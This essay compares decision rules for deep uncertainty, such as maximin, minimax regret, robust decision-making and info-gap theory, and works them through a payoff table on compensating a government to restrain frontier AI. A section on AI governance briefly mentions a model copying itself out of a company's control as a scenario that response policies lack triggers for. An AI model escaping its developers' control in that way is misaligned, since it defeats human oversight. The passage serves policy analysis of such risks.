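*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. People may lack sharp probabilities and decide as if the odds were unfavourable, or they may give worse outcomes more weight. Each reason leads to a less extreme rule than maximin.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed the best-known rule of the first kind, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The government starts with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution and chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest.

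Suppose, treating payoffs as utilities, that a government accepts any distribution in which loss of control has a probability between 5 and 25 per cent, the windfall between 5 and 15, and breakout between 10 and 30, with ordinary technology making up the rest. Both options do worst when loss of control is at 25 per cent, the windfall at 5 and breakout at 30:

developing: −100 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.40 + 300 × 0.05 − 10 × 0.30 = −11

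restraint: −40 × 0.30 + T = −12 + T

Sufficient compensation is 1, compared with 29 under expected value, which used a single distribution from within these ranges. The windfall now counts, but only at its lowest probability, so each further 100 in the windfall adds 5 to sufficient compensation instead of 10. If the set contains every possible distribution, sufficient compensation falls to −60, as under maximin. How cautious the government is therefore depends on the width of the set, which someone has to choose.

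Expected values can still be undefined under this rule. If developing AI has the outcomes of a Pasadena game under one distribution in the set, its expected utility under that distribution is undefined, and so is the minimum over the set. A distribution with a heavy tail only of gains causes no problem, because an expected value of plus infinity is never the lowest. A distribution with a heavy tail only of losses gives developing a value of minus infinity, so the government should choose restraint, however large the finite sacrifice, if restraint's own lowest expected value is finite. The government could leave such distributions out of the set, but deciding which to exclude amounts to choosing a cut-off.

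Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, develops the second kind of rule, which keeps the probabilities but gives worse outcomes extra weight. To value an option, start from its worst outcome and add each step up to a better one, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square that chance. With the single set of probabilities used before (10 per cent loss of control, 60 ordinary technology, 10 windfall and 20 breakout), the calculation is

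developing: −100 + 0.9² × 90 + 0.7² × 15 + 0.1² × 295 = −16.8

restraint: −40 + 0.8² × 40 + T = −14.4 + T

The government would pay 2.4 for the agreement. If the windfall were worth 1,000, it would instead ask for 4.6 to accept the agreement, so a large enough gain can still outweigh the danger. Buchak argues that policymakers who don't know how much risk future people would accept should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This is an attractive compromise for ordinary stakes, but it doesn't help when possible gains and losses are both extreme. If the value of developing follows a Cauchy distribution, squaring the probabilities makes the expected gain finite but leaves the expected loss infinite, so the government should pay any finite price for the agreement.

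### Extreme pessimism

The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951 and wrote that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested". In the payoff table, a government that gives up 59 for the agreement ends up with −99 under breakout and −59 in every other state. If it develops, it gets −100 under breakout and +5, +300 or −10 in the other states. Maximin favours the agreement because its worst outcome is −99 rather than −100, although developing is better in three of the four states and better by 359 in one of them.

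Economists made a similar charge against Rawls, that only someone with infinite risk aversion would choose this way. Sunstein rejects the charge because it assumes that the disaster is unlikely, and in the cases at issue nobody knows that. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, answer that people's choices always reveal probabilities of some kind. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices dogs make, and this does not show that dogs know the odds.

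I find no comparable reply when the government knows something about the odds.

 

Suppose all the experts agree that the chance of loss of control is at most 1 per cent. The maximin price stays at −60. Under expected value, with the chance at 1 per cent and ordinary technology making up the difference, the government would ask for about 38. Sunstein accepts that the objection that maximin is too cautious has force in such cases, and gives another example. A society faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser but still very bad hazards, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the potential catastrophes and have nothing left for the lesser hazards.

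### Ignoring the evidence

Savage also complained that under maximin a decision might stay the same however much experimental evidence there was. Manski gives a medical example. Doctors know the success rate of an existing treatment, say 50 per cent, and run a trial of a new one. Before the trial they must choose a procedure, such as "adopt the new treatment if more than 60 per cent of patients recover". If the new treatment is worse, any procedure that could lead to its adoption will sometimes do so by chance, and the average success rate will then be below 50 per cent. Only never adopting it guarantees 50 per cent. So maximin keeps the old treatment even if 990 out of 1,000 patients recover on the new one.

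Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a more general result for a policymaker with normally distributed data. Keeping the status quo regardless of the data is a maximin choice if the status quo's worst outcome in states where it is the better option is as bad as its worst outcome in any state. They also show that when even unlimited data might not reveal the better policy, no procedure is dominated, however eccentric, so a critic cannot dismiss this one on that ground.

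If restraint is the status quo, the result does not apply to the payoff table without a transfer. Restraint does worst under breakout, where developing would have been better, so evidence about which of the two dangers is real could still change the decision. The result does apply if the transfer is at least 30, because restraint is then at least as good as developing even under breakout, or if allies remove the whole breakout loss. A government with either deal could keep restraining under maximin whatever the results of safety tests, as long as loss of control remained on its list of possible states.

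A defender of maximin can say that the government should revise the list of possible states as evidence comes in. This would work if a test could rule out loss of control completely. But most evidence only makes a state less likely, and a government that removes a state for being too unlikely has started to use probabilities.

### Which disasters belong on the list

The price depends heavily on that list, as a few changes to the payoff table show.

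| Change to the payoff table | Worst outcome of developing | Worst outcome of restraint | Sufficient compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −40 + T | −60 |
| Remove breakout | −100 | 0 + T | −100 |
| Remove loss of control | −10 | −40 + T | 30 |
| Add lasting misery: −1,000 if developing, 0 + T if restraining | −1,000 | −40 + T | −960 |
| Add conquest by a rival: −20 if developing, −500 + T if restraining | −100 | −500 + T | 400 |

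Under expected value, adding either of the last two states with a probability of one in a million would change the price by about a thousandth of a unit or less. Under maximin, whoever can get a new disaster added to the list can set the price, and both supporters and opponents of a treaty can do this.

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel similarly criticizes arguments from existential risk as "Pascal's mugging", in which a remote chance of the end of humanity justifies any sacrifice. Broughel would instead require empirical evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. For a technology without precedent, that evidence might not appear until the disaster happens. Broughel does accept strict precautions against harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible.

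Defenders of precaution have their own way to exclude far-fetched catastrophes. Hopster notes that a catastrophe should pass a minimum test of plausibility before it justifies any measures, and that this test has several names, including Gardiner's "realistic outcomes" and the philosopher Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". The test excludes wholly fanciful disasters but works less well for contested ones because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is making at least a rough judgement of its probability.

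With AI, the result depends almost entirely on that judgement. If a government ignores any state with a probability below one in 10,000 and accepts Yann LeCun's estimate for loss of control, it removes that row and asks for 30. If it accepts an estimate just above the threshold, it keeps the row and would pay 60. A tiny disagreement about probability therefore moves the price by 90 units, although the main attraction of maximin was that it needed no probabilities.

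### When losses have no limit

Maximin also requires each option to have a worst outcome, or at least a limit to how bad it can be. If the possible losses from developing AI have no limit but those from restraint do, the government should pay any finite price for the agreement. If only the losses from restraint are unlimited, no transfer is large enough to make the agreement worth accepting.

If losses are unlimited under both options, maximin gives no reason to choose one over the other. Both have a worst case of minus infinity, and adding the transfer T to every outcome of restraint does not change that, however large T is. Montiel Olea and colleagues note the same problem in their setting, where every decision rule typically counts as maximin if both policies can turn out arbitrarily badly.

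Maximin fails to rank options more easily than expected value does, because it can fail even without heavy tails. A normal distribution has thin tails and a well-defined average but no lowest value, so two options with normally distributed payoffs tie under maximin.

Capping losses at a cut-off lets maximin give an answer, but the choice of cut-off determines that answer. If an analyst stops counting losses at 1,000 under both options before adding the transfer, the worst outcomes are −1,000 and −1,000 + T, and sufficient compensation is zero, as it is for any other shared cut-off. If the analyst stops at 1,000 for restraint and 2,000 for developing, the government would pay 1,000. The price changes by the full difference between the cut-offs, whereas under expected value with tails of the kind 1/v², the result changes only logarithmically when one cut-off is doubled.

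## Minimax regret, which limits how wrong a choice can turn out to be

Savage's complaint about maximin came with a remedy. In the same 1951 article, Savage proposed comparing each option with the best one available in the state that occurs, instead of looking at its payoff alone. The shortfall is the option's regret in that state. The word suggests an emotion, but here it means only a difference between two payoffs, and the decision-maker may never find out how large it was. Under minimax regret, the government works out the largest regret of each option and chooses the option for which it is smallest:

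min over a of [ max over s of ( best payoff available in s − W(a, s) ) ]

Some public bodies use this rule under the name "least worst regret". The table below applies it to the choice between developing and restraining, first without a transfer and then with a transfer of 100. For instance, under loss of control without a transfer, restraint has the best payoff, 0, so developing has a regret of 100.

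| State of the world | Develop, T = 0 | Restrain, T = 0 | Develop, T = 100 | Restrain, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Ordinary technology | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Windfall | 0 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Breakout | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 100 | 300 | 200 | 200 |

Without a transfer, the government develops, because its maximum regret is 100 if it develops and 300 if it restrains. A transfer reduces the regret of restraint in the windfall state and increases the regret of developing under loss of control, because a government that develops also misses the transfer.

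Let G be the largest gain that restraint forgoes and L the largest loss it avoids, both before any transfer. Here G is 300 and L is 100. For any transfer in the range that dominance allows, the largest regret of restraint is G − T and the largest regret of developing is L + T. They are equal when

G − T = L + T, so T = (G − L)/2 = (300 − 100)/2 = 100

Sufficient compensation is therefore 100, halfway between the limits of −100 and 300 that dominance sets. Expected value would give the same figure if the windfall and loss of control each had a probability of one half and nothing else could happen. So although minimax regret uses no probabilities, a government that follows it bargains as if the two extremes were equally likely.

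Minimax regret avoids the kind of choice that made maximin look ultra-pessimistic. A government that gave up 59 for the agreement, as maximin permits, would end up 359 short of the best achievable outcome in the windfall state. If it developed instead, it would fall short by at most 41 in any state. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends minimax regret for public policy because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best possible in every state. Maximin doesn't guarantee this, and the two rules agree only in special cases, particularly when the best achievable outcome is the same in every state.

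Minimax regret also lets trial results change the choice in the earlier medical example, which maximin did not. Never adopting the new treatment has a largest regret of 50 percentage points, because that treatment might cure everyone instead of half. If doctors instead adopt it when more than half of 1,000 trial patients recover, the largest regret is about 0.3 points, because they are likely to choose the worse treatment only when the two are almost equally good.

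### Why a larger windfall raises the price

Under minimax regret, each additional 100 in the windfall adds 50 to sufficient compensation, so a windfall of 1,000 raises it to 450. The same increase added only 10 under expected value, with the probabilities used there, and nothing under maximin.

By contrast, protection against breakout, which a maximin government wants before anything else, does not change the price here. Restraint loses at most 30 under breakout, far less than the 300 it forgoes in the windfall state. Even the small state that would lose 150 under breakout asks for 100, because developing would save it only 140 there. The most useful payment would arrive only if frontier AI would have been a windfall, but nobody can tell whether it would have been while everyone restrains.

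Minimax regret depends on the size of the differences between payoffs, whereas maximin depends only on their order, so under minimax regret it matters how much a government values further gains. Suppose again that the payoffs are changes to an income of 200. Under log utility, sufficient compensation falls from 100 to 24. With a risk aversion of 2, the government would pay 33 for the agreement, or nothing if the windfall is unlimited. Under maximin, it would pay 60 in all these cases.

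As with maximin, anyone who adds an extreme state to the list can move the price. Adding the state of lasting misery, where developing has a payoff of −1,000, lowers it from 100 to −350. Adding a windfall of 10,000 instead raises it to 4,950, even if nobody thinks the chance is better than one in a million. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reports a similar complaint among economists, that the worst cases behind theoretical results are often implausible in practice. Opocher regards this as the drawback of assuming so little in advance, and suggests that analysts could update the worst case as data come in. This remedy has the same limits here as under maximin.

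### Developing part of the way

Suppose the government can also develop AI partially, rather than only fully or not at all, perhaps by capping the computing power that laboratories use. Let d be the share of development that goes ahead. Assume that each payoff is an average of the two original payoffs, weighted by d and 1 − d, and that the other parties pay the government (1 − d)T for the share it restrains.

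The government then falls short by (1 − d)(G − T) in the windfall state and by d(L + T) under loss of control. As d rises, the first figure falls and the second grows, so the largest regret is smallest where they meet:

(1 − d)(G − T) = d(L + T), so d = (G − T)/(G + L)

Without a transfer, the government develops 75 per cent of the way. Its largest regret is 75, compared with 100 for full development and 300 for full restraint. A transfer of 100, which was enough to make it indifferent between the two extremes, now only lowers the share to 50 per cent. The share reaches zero when the transfer is 300, so full restraint requires a transfer three times as large as before. A transfer of 300 is also the upper limit that dominance sets.

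Manski derives the same formula for a planner who divides similar patients between two treatments without knowing which is better. Giving everyone the same treatment is the best choice in some states and the worst in others. Dividing the patients is never ideal, but it avoids the largest errors, as an investor does by holding several assets. With the same proportional payoffs, a planner who maximised expected welfare would give everyone the treatment with the higher average payoff.

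The other parties can secure full restraint with a smaller transfer if they pay nothing for partial restraint. A government that develops even slightly then loses the whole transfer, which adds to its regret under loss of control. It therefore prefers full restraint to any partial plan once T exceeds G²/(2G + L), or about 129.

Proportional payoffs make sense for patients if treating one has no effect on the others. They are much less plausible for frontier AI, where a single uncontrolled system might cause the whole loss. If any development risks the full loss of 100, while the gains and the transfer stay proportional, full restraint leaves a country 200 worse off instead of 300. The gains may not be proportional either. If a cure for most diseases needs the most capable systems, a country that stops halfway gives up most of the windfall and still accepts some danger.

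In Manski's view, dividing patients also lets the planner compare the results and adjust the shares for the next group. A government could learn from limited development too, provided it could recover from its early mistakes.

### Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones. Adding partial development does not by itself change the ranking of full development and full restraint. With proportional payoffs, a partial plan is never the best option in any state, so the regrets of the other two stay the same. The government prefers the new option to both, which is unobjectionable.

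The new option causes trouble when it is best in some state. Suppose the government can only develop or restrain, and the transfer is 110, slightly more than enough to make it restrain. Its officials then draw up a crash programme that skips safety tests. The programme would yield 350 in the windfall state and −200 under loss of control, and would match ordinary development in the other states.

| Option | Largest regret before the crash programme | Largest regret after |
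|---|---|---|
| Restrain, with T = 110 | 190 | 240 |
| Develop | 210 | 210 |
| Crash programme | Not available | 310 |

The government now switches to ordinary development, even though it rejects the crash programme and the payoffs of the other two options are unchanged. It switches because the regret from restraint is now measured against a windfall of 350. The compensation sufficient for restraint rises from 100 to 125. A government could therefore raise the compensation it requires by drafting plans it would never carry out.

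A defender of the rule can reply that regret is meant to depend on what was achievable. If the crash programme is feasible, a government that chooses restraint gives up the chance of 350. The defender can add that a government faces only one set of options at a time and need not be consistent across sets it will never face. This is reasonable for a planner working alone, but less convincing in a negotiation, where a government can influence which options are on the list.

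Another reply is to fix the standard of comparison in advance. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) compares each candidate policy with the best feasible policy in a given state of the world, whether or not that best policy is on the shortlist. Adding a candidate to the shortlist then leaves every existing regret unchanged. For AI, the parties to a treaty would first have to agree on which policies are feasible, including whether to count a programme as reckless as this one.

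Maximin passes Chernoff's test but has a comparable fault, because damage that is the same under both options can change its result. Suppose an asteroid would do 500 of damage in the ordinary-technology state whatever the government chose. Both options would then have their worst outcome in that state, and the maximin price would move from −60 to 5. The minimax regret price would stay at 100, because damage common to both options cancels out. Both rules are sensitive to things that seem irrelevant, but with minimax regret the parties can limit the problem by agreeing on the options before they discuss the price.

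### Two studies of climate policy

Climate policy poses a similar problem, because the models disagree and researchers have no accepted way of weighting them. DeCanio and colleagues combine six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent a year. The discount rate determines how much less a future cost counts than a present one. They treat each of the 42 combinations as a state of the world and work out the best path of emissions cuts for it. They then test all 42 paths, and a policy of no cuts, in every state.

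With middling assumptions about costs and damage, the policies have the following largest regrets, as a share of the discounted value of future world output:

| Policy | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| The minimax-regret choice, designed for a 2% discount rate | 0.27% |
| Paths designed for a 1% rate | 0.36% to 0.53% |
| Path designed for a 7% rate and the least sensitive climate model | 13.5% |
| No emissions cuts | 44% |

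Under all nine sets of assumptions about costs and damage, the rule selects a path designed for a 2 per cent rate. In seven of the nine, warming peaks below 2°C even if the most sensitive of the six models is right.

People disagree about the discount rate partly on ethical grounds, because it affects how much the welfare of future generations counts. DeCanio and colleagues treat this disagreement like any other uncertainty and suggest that minimax regret could help people reach a consensus. Each person can see how far a policy falls short by their own standards, and the rule keeps the largest shortfall as small as possible. Savage described the rule similarly, as a compromise for a group whose members assign different probabilities.

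The same argument applies to people who are certain of opposite things about AI. Manski calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes". If payoffs are proportional and there is no transfer, a person who is sure of the windfall and a person who is sure of loss of control both expect a shortfall of 75 from developing 75 per cent of the way.

In a larger study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) test policies against 100 model structures, which combine different socioeconomic scenarios, climate models, damage estimates and assumptions about removing carbon from the air. They find the best policy for each structure and then run all 100 policies through all 100 structures. The minimax-regret policy brings carbon dioxide emissions to net zero by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier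 than a policy that maximises average welfare with equal weight on every structure. Peak warming ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C under the minimax-regret policy, but reaches 5°C in the worst combination of policy and structure.

The reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much leads, on average, to about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little. If we compare only the largest regrets, the ratio is about 15. The highest regrets occur in structures where warming has a lasting effect on economic growth, so the result depends heavily on whether those estimates of damage belong on the list. However, Rennels and colleagues find that a policy chosen for its low average regret also reaches net zero in 2050, so the preference for fast cuts does not depend only on the worst case.

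In both studies, the rule favours precaution because the largest regrets come from doing too little. In the payoff table, the largest regret comes from missing the windfall, so the rule favours development. If loss of control meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the rule would favour restraint, and the government would give up as much as 350 for the agreement.

### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

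The economist Li Gan applies minimax regret to AI development in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the paper, a regulator decides how a laboratory divides its computing power between research on stronger models, research on safety and serving customers. The shares start at 50, 5 and 45 per cent. The regulator must set new shares before knowing how safety research works, and Gan lists 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive than expected. In others, it also speeds up the development of stronger models.

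The regulator can delay each advance in capability by at most 12 months and must keep customers' losses within a budget. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control) under the regulator's chosen split, compared with the best split for a regulator who knew which possibility was true.

With the smallest budget that Gan tests in this exercise, the rule selects these shares:

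| What happens to computing power when research on stronger models ends | Stronger models | Safety | Customers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use it at once | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 5.9 points |
| Customers cannot use it | 41% | 14% | 45% | 4.9 points |

Nearly all the regret comes from uncertainty about whether safety research also speeds up development of stronger models. In the ten possibilities where it does not, the regulator loses at most 0.15 points by committing early. This suggests that a regulator in Gan's scenario should first investigate whether safety research has this effect, though the scenario's risk figures are assumptions rather than estimates.

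A choice can have low regret and still carry a high risk. In Gan's central case, the chosen split lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent when customers can use the spare computing power immediately. In another case, where the danger continues after research on stronger models ends, the probability of catastrophe is above 99 per cent, but the regulator has no regret because no feasible split does better. A government that looked only at regret could mistake such a choice for a safe one.

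Gan points out that probabilities compress differences near certainty, so a regulator who measured regret by the underlying rate of danger might rank the splits differently. Gan also measures regret against splits from a fixed grid of possible shares, and a split off the grid might do better. The small regrets therefore show how little the regulator loses by not knowing the technology, but only among the splits Gan tested.

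### Regret as a debt

Opocher suggests thinking of regret more concretely, as the compensation a policymaker would owe people for what a wrong decision cost them. The largest regret is then the most the policymaker could owe.

Other countries pay the transfer to the government in return for restraint, whereas the government would owe this debt to its own people if its choice proved wrong. With a transfer of 100, it would owe them 200 if it restrained and AI would have been a windfall, or 200 if it developed AI and lost control. Sufficient compensation is the transfer that makes the largest possible debt the same for both choices.

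Opocher concedes that the debt may not be real, because some losses have no monetary value and some mistakes are impossible to identify. Both problems arise with frontier AI. Nobody would be left to pay or collect the debt if loss of control killed everyone, and citizens could not prove that they had missed a windfall if an agreement held. The idea of a debt is still useful for comparing options, but a finance ministry could not set money aside for such a debt or insure it.

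### When gains and losses have no limit

The formula (G − L)/2 gives a price only if G and L are both finite. If only G is unlimited, no finite transfer is enough. If only L is unlimited, the government should pay any finite price for the agreement. If both are unlimited, the formula becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Both options then have an infinite largest regret whatever the transfer, so the rule cannot rank them. Partial development does not help, because every mix of the two also has an infinite largest regret.

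As with maximin, this failure can occur without heavy tails. When a government chooses between a normally distributed payoff and a fixed one, its possible regret has no upper limit whichever it picks.

Cut-offs make sufficient compensation finite but largely determine its size. If restraint has a payoff of zero and analysts count gains from developing up to B and losses up to A, sufficient compensation is (B − A)/2. With both cut-offs at 1,000, it is zero. Raising the cut-off for gains to 10,000 increases it to 4,500, whereas the same change moved the expected value by only 0.23 in the earlier example with 1/v² tails. The share developed without a transfer, B/(A + B), is less sensitive. It rises from 50 to 91 per cent, and it stays the same if analysts raise both cut-offs in proportion.

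Minimax regret has an advantage over maximin when payoffs are unlimited, because it needs limits only on the differences between options. It ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game because choosing Pasadena has a regret of one dollar in every state and choosing Altadena has none. The rule could also work for a country that would face almost the same extremes whether it developed AI or left that to others. If developing were never better by more than 80 or worse by more than 50, a payment of 15 would be enough to compensate the country for leaving development to others, however extreme the payoffs.

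## Robust decision-making, which tests options across many futures

Under minimax regret, a single far-fetched scenario can determine the choice. Robust decision-making also uses regret, but analysts calculate it across thousands of simulated futures and then try to improve the options. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed the method at RAND for decisions whose effects last for decades. Their *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) calls a strategy robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of plausible futures, including when people with different values judge the results. The parties don't have to agree on a forecast first. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) still describes the aim as to improve decisions rather than predictions.

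### How the method works

Analysts start by listing four things:

- the uncertainties, which the decision-makers cannot control
- the policy levers, which are the actions they can take
- the relations, or rules in a model that link actions and uncertainties to results
- the measures of success, which may differ between the parties.

A computer then runs each option through many combinations of the uncertainties, and the analysts calculate the option's regret in each one. They sometimes divide the regret by the best achievable result, because falling $100 short matters more when the best result is $200 than when it is $1 million.

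Analysts then look for futures in which a promising option does badly. *Thinking inside the box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) calls this step scenario discovery. An algorithm searches the simulations for a few simple conditions that the failures share, such as slow growth combined with high energy prices. The conditions are useful if they cover most of the failures and few of the successes.

The analysts then revise the option to deal with those conditions and test it again. They often make it adaptive, so that it changes when certain warning signs appear. Finally, they show the decision-makers what each remaining option costs and where it still fails.

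Lempert and colleagues applied this method to global sustainable development. They found that no fixed policy was robust, whether it continued the present course or began a crash effort. The most promising policy set environmental milestones ten years ahead and adjusted the effort each year, within limits on cost. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, call such a limit a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions cuts happen without becoming too expensive. A group of experts then invented surprises to test whether the policy would still work.

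### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to seven American states, and nobody knows how much will flow in it by mid-century. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) used robust decision-making to plan through 2060. It combined several scenarios for supply and demand with two sets of rules for operating the main reservoirs in more than 20,000 simulations.

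Without new measures, the system often failed, for instance because Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet above sea level. One set of conditions linked to failure was a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year together with a drought in which the average was below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

The planners received over 150 proposals, such as desalination and paying farmers to use less water, and built four portfolios from them. They first tested a fixed plan that adopted everything in the largest portfolio as soon as possible. On some measures, this cut the share of years with failures from over 50 per cent to as little as 5 per cent. They then tested adaptive plans that adopted options only when warning signs appeared. For Lake Mead, the signs were a water level of 1,040 feet and a five-year average flow of 13.35 million acre-feet, which gave about three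 years' notice. Waiting for such signs cut the yearly cost in 2060 by more than 25 per cent compared with the fixed plan.

The adaptive portfolios cost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year by 2060, and possibly $7 billion if climate models are right about future flows. When flows were lowest, one portfolio better protected the upstream states, while another better protected those downstream. All four slightly increased the risk of floods, because fuller reservoirs have less room for a surge of water. The Bureau of Reclamation did not name a best portfolio and left the states to weigh these differences.

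### Testing an agreement on AI restraint

For an agreement on AI, the main uncertainties would include the chance of breakout, the pace of AI progress and the size of the windfall. The levers could be a flat transfer, a payment on breakout and a payment on windfall. The measure of success could be whether regret stays within a ceiling.

Suppose the government wants restraint to have a regret of no more than 100 in any state. Without a transfer, restraint fails only in the windfall state, where its regret is 300. A flat transfer of 200 would fix the problem, and so would 200 paid only if the windfall arrives. A stricter ceiling requires payments in more states:

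| State of the world | Payment for a ceiling of 100 | Payment for a ceiling of 20 | Payment for a ceiling of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary technology | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Windfall | 200 | 280 | 300 |
| Breakout | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Flat transfer that would do the same | 200 | 280 | 300 |

Analysts using this method revise an option for the futures in which it fails, so they arrive at a schedule of payments rather than a flat transfer. A flat transfer large enough for the windfall future also pays the government in three futures where it needs little or nothing. With the probabilities used earlier (10 per cent loss of control, 60 ordinary technology, 10 windfall and 20 breakout), paying 200 only in the windfall future costs the other countries 20 on average, compared with 200 for the flat transfer.

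Different countries also need different schedules. The small state with a hostile neighbour has a regret of 140 under breakout, so it needs 40 for breakout as well as 200 for windfall.

The size of the windfall is uncertain too. If simulated windfalls go up to 1,000, a flat transfer of 200 fails whenever the windfall is above 300. The analysts could revise the agreement so that the payment equals the windfall minus 100. The other countries might want their own safeguard, such as a maximum payment of 500. Restraint would then fail only when the windfall was above 600.

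### Warning signs and the timing of payments

A payment that depends on a windfall needs a trigger that people can observe. No one can see whether there is a windfall while every country holds back, so the parties would have to use indirect evidence, perhaps the gains from weaker systems that the agreement still allows. If the parties miss a real windfall, the government receives nothing and its regret is 300. A flat transfer avoids this risk, so it is worth considering despite its cost. Countries might also break a promise to pay later.

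Breakout is easier to define, but if AI progresses quickly, a payment may come too late to help. Lake Mead's managers would have about three years' notice of trouble. But if a rival could go from its first breach to a decisive system in six months, a defence fund that took a year to pay out would be useless. Simulations could vary both delays to show how quickly the money would have to arrive. For fast breakouts, the parties might need to put the money or equipment in place beforehand.

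As a last step, analysts can calculate how likely the remaining failures must be to justify a different choice. With a flat transfer of 100, restraint still exceeds the ceiling in the windfall state. If the other three states keep their relative probabilities, developing has the higher average payoff only when the chance of a windfall is above about 34 per cent. Without a transfer, that threshold is about 0.4 per cent. Officials who cannot agree on the exact chance of a windfall may still agree that it is below a third.

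### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a related approach called info-gap theory. The analyst starts with a best estimate and a required result, then works out how wrong the estimate could be before an option might miss the requirement:

robustness of a = the largest α for which [ min over u in U(α) of R(a, u) ] ≥ r

Here r is the required result, R(a, u) is the result of option a when the uncertain quantities have the values u, and U(α) contains all values within distance α of the estimate. The government chooses the option with the greatest robustness.

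Suppose the government takes the probabilities above as its estimate and requires an average payoff of at least zero. The probabilities of loss of control, windfall and breakout may each be wrong by up to α percentage points, with ordinary technology making up the difference. Developing has an estimated average payoff of 21 and loses 4.15 for each point of error in the worst direction, so its average stays at or above zero for errors of up to about 5 points. Restraint has an estimated average payoff of T − 8 and loses only 0.4 per point, because breakout is the only state that lowers its payoff. Compensation T of about 10 is therefore enough for restraint to meet the requirement over the same range of error.

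Sufficient compensation rises with the average that the government requires. It is about 19 if the government requires an average of 10. If the government requires 21, developing has no room for error and sufficient compensation is 29, the same as under expected value.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argues in *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* that info-gap theory is a case of maximin. The decision-maker chooses an option and a value of α together, trying to make α as large as possible, while an imagined opponent looks for a value in U(α) that breaks the requirement. Ben-Haim and a co-author had denied the equivalence, but Sniedovich says they compared info-gap theory with a version of maximin in which α was fixed in advance.

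The example supports Sniedovich. A government that used maxmin expected utility and considered every distribution within about 5 points of the estimate would also ask for 10.

Ben-Haim and the economist Maria Demertzis reply, in a passage that Sniedovich quotes, that maximin requires analysts to know how wrong their model could be, while info-gap theory requires them to know only how wrong it could be with the outcome still acceptable. They add that knowledge about worst cases tends to be the least reliable. Their reply identifies a practical difference, though it doesn't refute the mathematical point. Officials may find it easier to say what result they need, as info-gap theory requires, than to say how wide the range of probabilities is, as maxmin expected utility requires.

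The dependence on a best estimate is a more serious weakness for AI. Allowing an error of 5 points around an estimate of 10 per cent tests developing only for chances of loss of control from 5 to 15 per cent, which leaves out Geoffrey Hinton's 50 per cent. If his figure were right and the chance that AI proves to be ordinary technology were 20 per cent, developing would have an average payoff of −21 and miss the requirement even with no error in the estimates. An analyst could repeat the calculation for many estimates, but that would be close to robust decision-making.

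### Proposals for AI governance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision-making for AI companies' policies for handling dangerous capabilities. These policies are already partly adaptive, because companies promise stronger safeguards when their tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. But each company designs its own triggers, mostly for one type of hazard at a time. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. Existing policies have no explicit trigger or response for this.

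Mengesha proposes a public register of plans for responding to scenarios written by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

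Parts of this could carry over to a treaty on restraint. A schedule of payments is also a set of conditional promises by each party, and governments could file and test it in the same way. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people preferred to cooperate but stopped contributing enough to prevent a catastrophe when they were unsure where the danger threshold lay. If governments behave similarly, uncertainty about when AI becomes dangerous could cause an agreement to fail, and a simulation should include that possibility.

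The register is a proposed institution, and it would not by itself estimate what would be lost by restraining AI. It is unclear whether anyone has used robust decision-making to model an agreement to forgo frontier AI. Such a study would need a model of how governments, companies and rivals respond to each other, which is much harder to build than a model of a river.

### What the simulations can miss

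Lempert and colleagues say that the method is most vulnerable to too narrow a set of futures. They would therefore rather include some impossible futures than leave out important ones, and later remove any that affect the result and prove implausible. This is sensible for finding weaknesses in a plan, but an implausible future can be expensive when the aim is to set a price. For example, including a windfall of 10,000 raises the flat transfer needed for a ceiling of 100 from 200 to 9,900. If the possible windfall has no limit, the largest one in the simulations acts as a cut-off.

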